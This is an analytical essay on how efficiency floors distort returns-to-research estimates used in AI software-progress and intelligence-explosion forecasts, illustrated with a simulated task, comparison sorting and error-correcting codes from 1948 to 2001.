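# How floors and physical limits distort proportional measures of AI efficiency progress

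## How AI efficiency is counted, and what a limit does to the count

AI efficiency progress is a reduction in the compute, energy or time that a given piece of AI work needs. Researchers mostly measure it proportionally, so halving the compute needed for the same work counts as doubling efficiency, whether compute falls from 100 units to 50 or from 2 units to 1. Forecasts of AI progress rely heavily on these measures, especially forecasts of what happens once AI systems do the AI research.

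If a task needs 100 units of compute today and no method can do it with fewer than 50, the requirement can halve only once more. If it has halved every year so far, that trend can continue for one more year at most, no matter how many people work on the problem or how good they are.

More likely, progress would slow before it reached the minimum. Suppose that researchers each year remove half of whatever compute is still removable:

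| Year | Compute needed | Still removable | Efficiency gain that year | The same gain in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | | |
| 1 | 75 | 25 | 33% | 0.42 |
| 2 | 62.5 | 12.5 | 20% | 0.26 |
| 3 | 56.3 | 6.3 | 11% | 0.15 |
| 4 | 53.1 | 3.1 | 6% | 0.08 |

Each year's progress was as good as the last when measured against what was possible. Someone who looks only at the percentages could reasonably conclude that research on this task is drying up, but would be wrong to extend that conclusion to a task whose minimum is a thousand times lower.

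### Units

A fixed task is one whose required result, such as a set test score, stays the same as methods improve. Its efficiency, E, is the inverse of the amount of resource it needs. The floor, F, is the least resource anyone could use to do the task under stated rules, so the ceiling on efficiency is 1/F. The excess (the third column of the table) is what current methods use above the floor. For large gains, people switch from doublings to orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, or about 3.3 doublings. Compute is usually measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations.

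Effective compute measures hardware and software progress on one scale by multiplying physical compute by the efficiency gain of the software that uses it. If a lab trains a model on 10^25 FLOP with methods ten times as efficient as last year's, it has 10^26 FLOP of effective compute in last year's terms. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, explains in its Gradient Updates newsletter that the lab can use this gain either to reach last year's capability with a tenth of the compute, or to use the same compute and reach a capability that would have needed ten times as much with last year's methods. The newsletter's best guess is that training efficiency now improves about 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×.

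Multiplying by a single gain also assumes that the gain is the same at every scale, which is doubtful. Epoch AI cites experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, that compared the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP, so its efficiency gain can only be stated for a given amount of compute.

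### The law of motion

To forecast efficiency one needs a rule that ties it to research. The usual choice comes from the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 for the productivity of whole economies. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, review the ways of fitting it to data, and AI forecasters have taken it over more or less unchanged:

dE/dt = a R^λ E^(1−β)

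- dE/dt is the speed at which efficiency rises.
- R is research effort per year, for instance the number of researchers at work.
- λ (lambda) is the payoff from adding researchers at the same moment. At λ = 1, twice the researchers means twice the speed. At λ = 0.6 it means about 1.5 times the speed, because people duplicate each other's work.
- β (beta) is the rate at which improvements get harder to find as efficiency rises.
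- a is a constant that matches the equation to the speed of progress at some starting date.

Dividing both sides by E turns the speed into a growth rate:

(dE/dt)/E = a R^λ E^(−β)

If a research team stays the same size, each doubling of efficiency divides its yearly percentage gain by 2^β, so the gain stays constant indefinitely only if β is zero.

Now let research effort and efficiency both grow exponentially, at steady rates g_R and g_E. The left side of the equation is then constant, so the right side must be constant too. R^λ grows at the rate λg_R while E^(−β) shrinks at the rate βg_E, and the two cancel only if λg_R = βg_E. Rearranging gives

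r = λ/β = g_E/g_R

This ratio is the returns to research. If efficiency doubles every year and research effort doubles every two years, r is 2.

Forecasters often define r in terms of cumulative research effort, N, which is the total research input, such as person-years of work, spent on a problem up to a given date. Here r is the number of times efficiency doubles when N doubles once. The definitions agree on a steady exponential path, because N is the running total of R and grows at the same rate as R when R grows exponentially.

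The formula is useful because it needs only two growth rates, which are often the only data available in AI. But it is crude. Erdil and colleagues find that the simple division can differ from more careful estimates by a factor of 3 or more. The result also depends on how research input is measured. For chess software, the input could be the number of people who work on the leading engines, or the number of people worldwide who write game-playing programs. In a young field the smaller group can grow far faster than the larger one, so counting only the smaller group gives a lower r.

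### The threshold at r = 1

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* works out what the law implies once AI systems do all the research and the stock of compute is fixed at c. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so research effort is R = cE. Substituting this into the law gives a growth rate proportional to E^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, so that r exceeds 1, growth speeds up as efficiency rises, and efficiency mathematically becomes infinite at a finite date. If r is below 1, growth slows down, and if r is exactly 1, growth stays exponential.

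Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a toy version. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two AI researchers. Suppose each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last. The second needs six papers, which two researchers write in three months, and the third needs eighteen, which four researchers write in four and a half. Progress slows (r is about 0.63). Now suppose each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last. The second doubling then takes a month and a half, each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before it, and the infinite series of doublings takes eight months in total (r is about 1.7). Forethought calls this accelerating case a software intelligence explosion.

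Both models treat thinking as the only input to research, but real AI research also requires experiments, which use compute. Epoch AI warns that the simple model overstates the case for an explosion if better software doesn't much reduce the compute those experiments need. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) accounts for this by giving research labour its own exponent α, smaller than 1, which changes the condition for acceleration to λα/β > 1. Published estimates of r for AI software fall on both sides of the threshold, so a modest bias in either direction could change the conclusion.

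### The law has no ceiling

Above the threshold, the law gives infinite efficiency, which is clearly unrealistic. Efficiency is also unbounded below the threshold, though this is easier to overlook. In the toy fizzle, each doubling takes longer than the last, but the doublings never stop, and after enough of them the task would need less than one operation.

Forethought gives several reasons for using a law like that. The cost of many technologies, including solar panels and transistors, has fallen by a steady percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, sometimes over several decades. Economists use similar equations for growth in general. And a new idea typically improves software by some proportion, whatever the starting point, as when a better algorithm makes training twice as efficient. That last premise fails when there is a floor. An idea that would have saved 500 units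 when the task needed 1,000 can't save more than 3 when the task needs 53 and the floor is 50. Forethought says the form of the law is one of the likelier places for a mistake that would overturn its analysis. It also accepts that r has to reach zero at a physical limit, and says it is unclear how quickly r would fall before then.

According to a test from Erdil and colleagues, the law applies if exponentially growing research input eventually produces exponentially growing efficiency. A fixed task with a floor fails this test.

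People fit the law to such tasks anyway, and the table at the start shows what they would get. Assume that cumulative research effort doubled every year. The last column then gives the measured r, which falls from 0.42 to 0.08 in four years even though each doubling of research removed the same share of the excess. Run the same process on a task that starts at 10,050 units with the same floor of 50, and the first year gives an r of 0.99, with nothing in the data to hint that a floor exists. (The full path of efficiency is a logistic curve: exponential at the start, flat at the end.)

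So estimates of r can be biased in either direction. An r estimated on a task close to its floor is too low for AI systems that are still far from theirs. An r estimated far from the floor is about right for systems that remain far from it, but too high if a forecaster extends it to the limit.

### How anyone knows where the limit is

Some limits can be proved from mathematics or thermodynamics. A sorting method that works by comparing items needs a certain minimum number of comparisons, and no future discovery will change that. The proof assumes that the method compares items, however, so it doesn't apply to methods that sort without comparisons.

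A practical limit is the best that current technology can do, such as the lowest energy per operation for one type of chip. It constrains engineers who work with that chip as firmly as a mathematically proven limit would. But it moves when the technology changes, so an efficiency curve that has flattened at a practical limit may start climbing again.

The limits that matter most for forecasts of AI software are conjectured. Forecasters compare the compute used to train an AI system with the computation a human brain performs while a person grows up, then guess how much better than the brain a learning method could get. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* sets its ceiling this way. In the LessWrong thread on the paper, one co-author says he asked various people in what ways efficiency could exceed the brain's and how large they guessed the gains would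 be, then had others review the answers. He calls the resulting estimates "especially speculative" and grants that a critic could fairly ask for a much wider range. Such an estimate is still useful, since the alternative in practice is a law with no ceiling at all, but it doesn't prove where the limit is.

### Downward and upward limits

Developers can use an efficiency gain to build a cheaper system or a more capable one. In Forethought's examples from OpenAI, GPT-3.5 Turbo did mostly what GPT-3.5 did, faster and at lower cost, while GPT-4 was a more capable model. Each use has a limit. The downward limit is the least compute that can produce a fixed capability, and the upward limit is the greatest capability that a fixed amount of compute can produce.

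Effective compute treats the two directions as interchangeable. That may do little harm far from any limit, but near one they are no longer equivalent. Forethought suspects that there is much less room downward than upward, because the downward direction has very hard limits. For example, nobody could train a human-level AI with the compute that GPT-4 uses for one forward pass, which is a single run through the network to produce one fragment of text. The upward direction presumably has a limit too, but it is harder to identify.

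Distillation, the training of a small model on the outputs of a larger one, produces a gain in one direction only. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of BERT, the language model it imitated, with 3% of the training compute. That is a downward gain of more than thirtyfold. Distillation offers no way to surpass BERT with the compute that BERT used, because someone has to train the larger model first.

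The simplest way to measure software progress is to fix a benchmark and a passing score, then track how little compute is needed to reach that score. This is also the measure that a floor distorts most. But forecasts of a software intelligence explosion depend mainly on how much more capable AI could become on the same chips. If the compute needed to pass the benchmark stops falling, that may mean only that the benchmark was easy, and if it is still falling fast, techniques like distillation may account for part of the drop.

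## A simulated task whose minimum compute is known

Compute on a real task may stop falling because of a floor, because researchers have moved on, or because the remaining ideas are hard, and these causes are difficult to separate. Simulating a task lets us choose the floor and calculate exactly what a proportional measure gives at each distance from it.

Write the compute that the task needs as

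C = F + kN^(−ρ)

The floor F is constant. The other term, the excess, shrinks as cumulative research effort N grows. The constant k sets the excess's initial size, and ρ (rho) sets how fast research reduces it. Each time N doubles, the excess is divided by 2^ρ. The task that went from 100 units towards a floor of 50 follows this rule with ρ = 1 if research doubled every year.

The returns to research, r, follow in two steps. A 1% rise in N cuts the excess by about ρ% and leaves the floor alone, so total compute falls by ρ% times the excess's share of the total. Since efficiency is the inverse of compute, it rises by the same percentage. That gives

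r = ρ(1 − F/C) = ρ(1 − E/E_max)

where E_max = 1/F is the ceiling on efficiency. Far from the floor r is practically equal to ρ, and at the floor it is zero.

Here is the task with ρ = 1.4, starting at 1,000 times its floor:

| Compute, as a multiple of the floor | Cumulative research (start = 1) | r | Compute saved by the next doubling of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.40 | 62% |
| 100 | 5.2 | 1.39 | 61% |
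| 10 | 29 | 1.26 | 56% |
| 3.5 | 72 | 1.00 | 44% |
| 2 | 139 | 0.70 | 31% |
| 1.25 | 374 | 0.28 | 12% |

Each doubling of research removes 62% of the excess compute throughout the table. But r hardly changes while compute falls a hundredfold, then drops from 1.26 to 0.28 over the last eightfold reduction.

r falls below 1, the threshold for a software intelligence explosion in the simple model, when compute is 3.5 times the floor and fewer than two doublings of efficiency remain. In general, the crossing comes at C/F = ρ/(ρ − 1), so with ρ = 1.2 it would come at six times the floor. Forethought's forecast uses a different rule, in which r falls steadily with each doubling of efficiency, and the slowdown comes much earlier.

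To see the path over time, let N grow exponentially at a rate g. Efficiency then grows at the rate rg, which means

(dE/dt)/E = ρg(1 − E/E_max)

This is the logistic equation, and its solution is

E(t) = E_max / (1 + e^(−ρg(t − t₀)))

with t₀ the date at which efficiency reaches half its ceiling. If research doubles every year, the task above needs 4.9 years to get from 0.1% of the ceiling to 10%, and another 4.5 years to get from 10% to 90%. On an ordinary plot the curve is S-shaped. On a logarithmic scale, which is how people usually plot efficiency, it is a straight line that bends over and goes flat.

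The logistic shape depends on research growing exponentially. If AI systems took over the research and N grew faster than that, the curve over time would have a different shape. The formula for r would still hold because it does not include time.

### Why a power law

Treating research as a search gives a reason to expect the excess to shrink as a power of research. Muth made this argument for factories in *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function* (1986). In the model, engineers try designs at random from a fixed population and keep the best so far. This produces the power law that manufacturers often observe between unit cost and cumulative output, and implies that cost reduction eventually stops.

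*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) works through the simplest version. Designs have costs spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the best design so far costs c, the chance that the next one beats it is also c. A design that beats it halves the cost on average, whatever the value of c, but each improvement tends to take longer to find than the last. After t trials the expected cost is 1/(1 + t). The lowest possible cost here is zero, so for a task with a higher floor, the result describes the cost above that floor.

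The exponent ρ depends on how rare very good designs are. If the share of designs with an excess below x is proportional to x^γ, then ρ = 1/γ. With γ = 2, for example, designs with half the excess are four times as rare, and ρ is 0.5. The exponent is smaller still when changing one component also changes the costs of others. If each trial redraws d components at once, McNerney and colleagues find an exponent of 1/(γd). In manufacturing, cost typically falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.32.

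By that standard 1.4 is high. Blind search would produce it only if designs were concentrated near the floor (γ of about 0.7). But researchers don't search blindly, and doubling research effort may produce more than twice as many trials if their tools also improve. The formula for r holds for any ρ. A higher ρ matters here because r can cross the threshold of 1 only if it starts above 1.

Search can also produce the constant r of the standard law. In Kortum's (1994) *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, researchers draw techniques from a distribution that never changes. Kortum proves that new inventions keep improving on old ones by the same average percentage only if that distribution is Pareto, in which better techniques become rarer at a steady rate but there is no best one.

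Charles Jones, the economist behind the law of motion, generalises this in *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022). After K random draws, the chance that the next one sets a record is about 1/K whatever the distribution. The distribution determines only the size of the improvement. With a Pareto distribution, the best design improves as a power of K forever, so r is constant. Jones points out that his theorem also covers bounded distributions. If the share of designs near the bound follows the x^γ rule, the distance to the bound shrinks as a power of K. In this search model, a forecaster who assumes a constant r is therefore assuming that there is always a design better than the best one so far by any given factor.

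### Which way the errors go

Suppose a forecaster has the full history of the simulated task, from 1,000 times the floor down to 1.25 times, and wants a single value of r. Efficiency has risen 800-fold, or 9.6 doublings. Cumulative research has risen 374-fold, or 8.5 doublings. Dividing one by the other gives 1.13. (A least-squares line through evenly spaced points would give about 1.2, because it puts less weight on the slow stretch at the end.)

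The value 1.13 is too low for the start of the task, when r was 1.40, and four times too high for the end, when r is 0.28. Because 1.13 is above the threshold of 1, a forecaster who put it into the simple model would predict acceleration from here on, although r has been below 1 for the last 2.4 doublings of research.

A forecast from the early data alone is worse. When the compute needed is ten times the floor, r is 1.26. Someone who assumes r stays constant will expect the next 13-fold increase in research to make the task 25 times as efficient, but the true gain is eightfold. A 25-fold gain is impossible because it would reduce the compute needed to 0.4 times the floor.

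The opposite mistake is to apply the returns measured on a nearly finished task to tasks that still have much room for improvement. Dividing the measured r by (1 − F/C) corrects for this, but requires knowing the floor F. At 1.25 times the floor, the correction gives 0.28/0.2 = 1.4, the same r as in the early part.

Researchers also tend to abandon a benchmark once progress on it slows and move to a harder one. If they abandon each task at ten times its floor and replace it with one that starts at a thousand times its own floor, every series gives an r of about 1.37. The steep decline in r then never appears in the data, however many tasks are included.

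Whether this counts as a bias depends on the forecast. *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) describes how such curves cascade as new products replace old ones, with each new curve starting where the last leaves off. If there will always be a harder task with plenty of room for improvement, 1.37 is the right number to use in the forecast. But how far AI software can improve on a fixed stock of chips has a single ceiling. The part of each curve near its floor is the most useful for forecasting that, and researchers stopped measuring before they reached it.

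### Telling a floor from harder ideas

Diminishing returns alone do not indicate a floor, because under the law of motion r stays at λ/β however large β is. The law gives a straight line on a plot of log E against log N, whether the slope is 2 or 0.2. A floor bends the line towards the horizontal.

The horizontal axis has to be cumulative research, not time. A team of constant size needs ten times as long to go from 100 person-years to 200 as to go from 10 to 20. Its efficiency gains per year would therefore shrink, and a plot against time would bend, even on a task with no floor.

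If the line is straight over a long range, the floor probably isn't close. The floor could still be fairly near, because at ten times the floor, r has fallen by only a tenth. A clear bend shows that r isn't constant, but doesn't by itself establish a floor.

Good designs may be rarer than a Pareto distribution implies. Jones works out the case in which the share of designs better than some level falls exponentially as the level rises. The best design found then improves with the logarithm of the number of draws, so r falls from about 0.22 after a hundred draws to 0.07 after a million, even though efficiency has no ceiling. In this case r halves every time efficiency doubles, from the beginning, whereas in the excess model r barely changes for a long time and then collapses within the last few doublings. Seeing the difference would require a long series.

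A bend can also come from adding up parts that improve at different speeds. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021), a review of how energy modellers forecast costs, describes this for electrolysers, the machines that split water to make hydrogen. The parts that get cheaper fastest soon make up little of the total cost, so the slower parts dominate and the overall rate of improvement falls until it matches that of the slowest part. A floor is the extreme case, in which some part of the cost can't improve.

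Even a flat stretch may be temporary. In simulations by McNerney and colleagues, technologies whose cost is dominated by a few components go through long periods of no progress, each followed by a sudden large drop in cost. Someone who fitted a curve during one of the flat periods could easily report a floor that wasn't there. In both this model and Muth's, costs also fall more slowly at first than the later power law would imply, so a line of log E against log N may initially steepen.

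*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) gives a more general reason for caution. A single model of how experience builds up produces exponential, logistic and power-law curves, depending on the assumptions about the learner and the environment. In one version, performance levels off short of full mastery because the learner forgets old skills as fast as it acquires new ones. This plateau would move if the rate of learning or forgetting changed.

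Finally, the line may bend because research input was measured incorrectly. If the input series counts people who joined the field but never worked on the task, N will seem to grow faster than it did and the line will flatten. If the researchers also had more compute for experiments each year, that could keep the line straight when it would otherwise have bent. Both problems could affect real series such as the record times in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

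### Why early data barely constrain the ceiling

Suppose that there is a floor and that everybody accepts the logistic curve. One might hope to fit the curve to the first years of data and read off where it will end. Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, tested how well this works, in a study he carried out with Alain Debecker. They simulated data from logistic curves under many different conditions, ran some 35,000 fits, and tabulated the uncertainty in each parameter. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the curve's range, with an error below 10% on each point, the ceiling is known to within 20% at 90% confidence. (In his 2007 essay Modis gives 95% confidence for roughly the same conditions.)

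Efficiency reaches half its ceiling late, when compute is down to twice the floor and only one doubling is left. By then, a task that started at 1,000 times its floor has used up nine of its ten doublings, and r has already fallen by half.

Earlier than that, very different ceilings fit the data about equally well. For example, suppose two tasks both start at 1,000 units with ρ = 1.4, but one has a floor of 1 unit and the other a floor of 10. When research has brought the first task down to 100 units, the second is at 108. An error of 10% on each point would hide this difference, yet the first task can still become 100 times as efficient, while the second can become only about 11 times as efficient.

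The errors aren't symmetrical either. Modis, who by his own count had fitted between 15,000 and 20,000 historical series by 2007, reports that fitting programs produce ceilings that are too low, and that noisier data make this worse. He compensates by fitting the same data several times with different weights and keeping the highest ceiling that seems reasonable. His forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low ten years later. He fairly replies to critics that this was within the expected error, and one forecast can't settle the matter, but it did miss in the direction he warns about. This suggests that a logistic curve fitted to AI progress will tend to leave too little room for further progress, whereas the law with constant r sets no limit.

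Real measurements of r are also too imprecise to show the early part of the decline. The best software data Epoch AI found come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test each proposed change and estimate how much it adds to playing strength. Epoch AI converted those gains into equivalent computing time, used the number of tests as the research input, and estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

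Suppose someone measured r that precisely on the simulated task, once far from the floor and once later. The two estimates would have to differ by about 0.42 for 95% confidence that r had changed. With ρ = 1.4, r does not fall that far until compute is about 3.4 times the floor, when r is already just below 1.

Epoch AI had even less evidence for four other areas of software: computer vision, reinforcement learning, linear programming and SAT solvers (programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true). The median estimate of r was above 1 in all four. But each estimate rests on a single average growth rate for efficiency over a period of years, which can't show whether growth sped up or slowed down during that period.

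### A unit that doesn't shrink

Someone who does know the ceiling can avoid most of this by counting progress in a different unit:

L = ln(E/(E_max − E)) = ln(F/(C − F))

Statisticians call this log-odds and use it mostly for probabilities. Here it compares the efficiency already achieved with the efficiency still to be gained. The right-hand form is often easier to work with. It is the negative logarithm of the excess as a fraction of the floor, so L rises as the excess falls.

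In the excess model, L rises by ρ ln 2 with every doubling of research, anywhere on the curve. With ρ = 1.4, that is 0.97 per doubling. A plot of L against log N is therefore a straight line with slope ρ. L is −6.9 at 1,000 times the floor, 0 at twice the floor and 1.4 at 1.25 times the floor. On the task that went from 100 units towards 50, L rises by 0.69 every year.

Far from the floor, using L makes almost no difference. When compute is 100 times the floor, halving it adds 0.70 to L and 0.69 to the ordinary logarithm of efficiency. The measure is only worth using within about a factor of ten of the floor, where a mistake about the floor also distorts L most.

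In the simulated task, going from 2 times the floor to 1.25 times takes a 2.7-fold increase in research. Someone who knows the correct floor recovers a ρ of 1.4 from this stretch. If they set the floor 20% too high, they get 2.8, because the compute above the floor seems to have almost vanished. If they set it 20% too low, they get 1.0. Modis's rule of thumb allows errors of about that size after half of the curve has been observed.

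Energy modellers face the same difficulty. Because costs can't fall forever, some modellers add a minimum that the learning curve approaches, for instance for the power block of a solar thermal plant or for electricity storage. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* warns that the exact minimum is hard to estimate and that a poor choice may lead people to misinterpret the models' results. Log-odds are therefore most useful for tasks with a mathematically proven floor, such as sorting by comparison.

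## Sorting and error-correcting codes: algorithms with a proven minimum

Mathematicians have proved a floor for some tasks, including sending data over a noisy radio link and sorting a list by comparing its items. After decades of research, the best methods for both are within a few per cent of the floor.

### Sorting by comparison

A comparison sort learns about a list only by asking which of two items should come first. Each question has two possible answers, so k questions can tell apart at most 2^k different starting orders. A list of n items can start in n! orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1). The method has to tell them all apart, because each needs a different rearrangement. Therefore 2^k must be at least n!, which means

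k ≥ log₂(n!)

Three items, for example, can start in six orders. Two comparisons distinguish only four, so some lists need a third.

For a million items, the lower bound, log₂(n!), is about 18.5 million comparisons. Liu (2021), in *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds*, gives merge sort as an example of a method whose number of comparisons grows no faster than this bound as lists get longer. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half the same way, and merges them. On a million items it makes 18.95 million comparisons at worst, which is 2.5% above the floor. Comparing every item with every other would take 500 billion comparisons, or 27,000 times the floor.

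Going from comparing all those pairs to using merge sort is a gain of 14.7 doublings, and all later research can add at most 0.04 of a doubling. In 1959 Lester Ford and Selmer Johnson published merge insertion, which sorts a million items with at most 18.60 million comparisons. That is only 1.8% fewer than merge sort, but it removes three quarters of merge sort's excess over the proven minimum. Programmers rarely use merge insertion because its extra bookkeeping takes longer than the comparisons it avoids.

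### Sorting by other rules

Radix sort doesn't compare numbers with each other. To sort a million 32-bit whole numbers, it can drop them into 256 piles according to their last 8 bits, collect the piles in order, and repeat with the next 8 bits. The list is sorted after four passes, which take four million moves in total. Radix sort needs fewer steps than sorting by comparisons because reading 8 bits distinguishes 256 possibilities, while a comparison distinguishes two.

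Four million moves can't be compared directly with 18.5 million comparisons, because a move and a comparison take different amounts of work. Still, 18.5 million steps is not the floor for sorting in general. The only lower bound Liu lists for sorting integers is the trivial one that a method has to read every item.

AlphaDev, a Google DeepMind system that Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) describe in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, learned by trial and reward to write sorting routines as low-level processor instructions. According to DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, the results made a widely used C++ sorting library up to 70% faster on short sequences and about 1.7% faster on sequences of more than 250,000 items. These gains in running time don't conflict with the comparison bound, because a program also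 spends time moving data and carrying out other instructions, and the bound doesn't limit how much of that work can be removed.

### Shannon's limit

A spacecraft sends bits as radio pulses, and noise in the receiver sometimes makes a 0 look like a 1. Putting more energy into each pulse makes these errors rarer. With an error-correcting code, the transmitter instead adds extra bits computed from the message, and the receiver uses them to correct errors. Sending the extra bits also takes energy, so a code is useful only if it saves more energy than it uses.

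Claude Shannon proved in 1948 how much a code can achieve. If the link has a bandwidth of W hertz and the signal is SNR times as strong as the noise, the rate of reliable transmission, R bits per second, is limited to

R < W log₂(1 + SNR)

Shannon also showed that a long code chosen at random will very probably come close to this limit. But the obvious way to decode it is to check the received signal against every possible message, and there are 2^1000 possible messages of 1,000 bits.

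Costello and Forney (2006), in *Channel Coding*, convert the limit into a least energy per bit. Let η (eta) be R/W, the bits sent per second for each hertz of bandwidth. Let E_b/N_0 be the energy spent per message bit, divided by the noise power per hertz. SNR is then η times E_b/N_0. Substituting this into Shannon's formula and rearranging gives

E_b/N_0 > (2^η − 1)/η

Engineers state E_b/N_0 in decibels (dB), ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. A difference of 3 dB is a factor of about two, and a difference of 10 dB is a factor of ten, so the decibel is a proportional measure.

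Without a code, getting only one bit in 100,000 wrong takes 9.6 dB. How far that can fall depends on the bandwidth, because extra bits need room:

| Bandwidth allowed | Floor | Greatest possible saving | The same saving as a factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as uncoded transmission uses (η = 2) | 1.76 dB | 7.8 dB | 6 |
| Twice as much (η = 1) | 0 dB | 9.6 dB | 9 |
| Unlimited (η near 0) | −1.59 dB | 11.2 dB | 13 |

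Most of the codes described below send two bits for every message bit, as in the middle row. Research on such codes could therefore gain at most a factor of nine in total, or a little over three doublings. These codes also use pulses with only two levels, which raises their floor from 0 dB to about 0.2 dB.

### The record from 1948 to 2001

The first codes used algebra to guarantee that the receiver could correct a certain number of errors. At one error in 100,000 bits, three early examples in Costello and Forney's history save only 0.9, 1.6 and 2.3 dB. They are short, and their decoders first round each pulse to a 0 or a 1. This rounding discards information about how clear each pulse was, which reduces the saving by roughly 2 dB.

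A convolutional code computes each transmitted bit from the current message bit and several earlier ones. Andrew Viterbi's 1967 decoding algorithm finds the most likely message without trying every possible one, and can take into account how clear each pulse is. Engineers soon realised that a fairly small code decoded this way could save around 6 dB.

For the 1977 Voyager mission, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory combined a convolutional code with a Reed–Solomon code, an algebraic code. Viterbi decoders, which decode the convolutional code, tend to make errors in bursts, and Reed–Solomon codes are good at repairing these. The resulting concatenated code saves 7.3 dB.

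Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima introduced turbo codes in 1993. The transmitter encodes the message twice, the second time with its bits in scrambled order. The receiver has a decoder for each version, and the two decoders repeatedly exchange estimates of how likely each bit is to be a 1. The code needs a signal-to-noise ratio per bit of only 0.7 dB. Many specialists assumed that the inventors had made a 3 dB mistake, but other laboratories confirmed the result within a year.

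Low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes link the bits through many checks, each covering only a few bits. Robert Gallager developed these codes, and a decoder that passes estimates back and forth, by the early 1960s. They were too complex for the electronics of the time, and researchers largely forgot them for more than thirty years. In *On the design of low-density parity-check codes* (2001), Chung, Forney and colleagues brought them extremely close to the floor.

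Chung and colleagues' best code has a theoretical threshold within 0.0045 dB of the floor, assuming an infinitely long code and unlimited decoding rounds. In their simulation, a somewhat simpler code with blocks of ten million bits came within 0.04 dB of the floor at one error per million bits. The simulated result is the one to compare with the performance of earlier codes.

| Code | Date | Energy per bit | Energy as a multiple of the floor | Energy saved by this step | Excess removed by this step |
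|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1948 | 9.6 dB | 8.7 | | |
| Convolutional | about 1970 | 3.6 dB | 2.2 | 75% | 85% |
| Concatenated | 1977 | 2.3 dB | 1.62 | 26% | 48% |
| Turbo | 1993 | 0.7 dB | 1.12 | 31% | 80% |
| LDPC (simulated) | 2001 | 0.24 dB | 1.009 | 10% | 92% |

The table uses a floor of 0.2 dB for every code, although the concatenated code's floor is a little lower because it sends slightly more extra bits than the others. The convolutional entry is the least precise, because Costello and Forney give its saving only as "on the order of 6 dB".

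### What the percentages would have suggested

Of the four steps, the one from turbo to LDPC codes saved the least energy but removed the largest share of the excess over the minimum. Energy savings averaged about 6% a year up to 1970, 4% from then until Voyager, 2% from Voyager to turbo codes, and 1.3% after that. A researcher who saw only these percentages would reasonably have concluded that coding research was becoming less productive.

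Log-odds, which measure progress against what was still possible, give almost the opposite result. They rose by about 0.09 a year until 1977, 0.10 a year until 1993, and 0.32 a year until 2001, so the rate of progress was steady for 45 years and then tripled.

Neither series measures productivity per researcher. Turbo codes set off what Costello and Forney call an explosion of research on LDPC codes, so the number of people working on the problem probably rose steeply after 1993. Costello and Forney also estimate that computing technology was about a million times faster in 2006 than in 1971. With more people and faster machines, each researcher could have contributed less even while log-odds rose faster. The falling percentages aren't evidence of this, because they would have fallen anyway as the excess ran out.

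By this stage, the measured progress also depends heavily on the exact floor. If the transmitter could use more than two signal levels, the floor would be 0 dB, and the step from turbo to LDPC codes would have removed about two thirds of the excess instead of 92%, although the energy saving would still be 10%. Treating the 0.0045 dB threshold as an achieved result would cause a larger error, because it would add another 2.2 to the log-odds even though no code had performed that well.

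Some coding theorists had suspected much earlier that the field was finished. A talk at a 1971 workshop in Florida became infamous for the claim that coding was dead. Costello and Forney suggest that the claim was about algebraic coding, which had reached diminishing returns. Practical codes at the time still used about twice the minimum energy. Methods from a different line of research, including one that Gallager had developed about ten years before the talk, later removed most of the excess.

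### What was still worth improving near the limit

According to Costello and Forney, saving even a fraction of a decibel in deep-space communication has "huge scientific and economic value", and the receiver on the ground can be as complex as necessary.

In other systems, the decoder's work is significant. The V.34 standard for telephone modems (1994) offered two optional codes. The first gained another 0.3 dB with four times the decoding work, and the second gained a further 0.15 dB with four times as much work again. The second code therefore needed about 10% less energy than the standard's basic code, but 16 times the decoding work.

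Long blocks cause delay as well. At a million bits per second, a receiver needs ten seconds to collect one of the ten-million-bit blocks in the LDPC simulation. That delay is acceptable for pictures of Jupiter but not for a telephone call. This led researchers to look for good LDPC codes with blocks of around 1,000 bits, even though shorter blocks usually need more energy.

Much of the later progress doesn't appear in the energy figures. Li Ping and Keying Wu designed codes that perform almost as well as turbo codes of the same length with about a tenth of the complexity. Richardson and Urbanke (2001), in *Efficient Encoding of Low-Density Parity-Check Codes*, worked on encoding, where the effort for a standard LDPC code grows roughly with the square of the block length. Others tried to stop the error rate of turbo codes from levelling off just below one in 100,000. Polar codes, a later family,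 provably reach Shannon's limit on a broad class of two-level channels with little encoding or decoding work, as *Expansion Coding for Channel and Source Coding* (2015) notes.

An estimate of returns based on energy per bit would count all this research as input and almost none of its results as output.

### How many algorithms have reached a known optimum

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, traced the history of 113 algorithm families through 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. A family consists of the algorithms that give exact solutions to the same problem. An algorithm counts as an improvement only if its worst-case number of steps grows more slowly with the size of the input. For example, merge insertion wouldn't count as an improvement on merge sort, because the number of comparisons grows in proportion to n log n for both.

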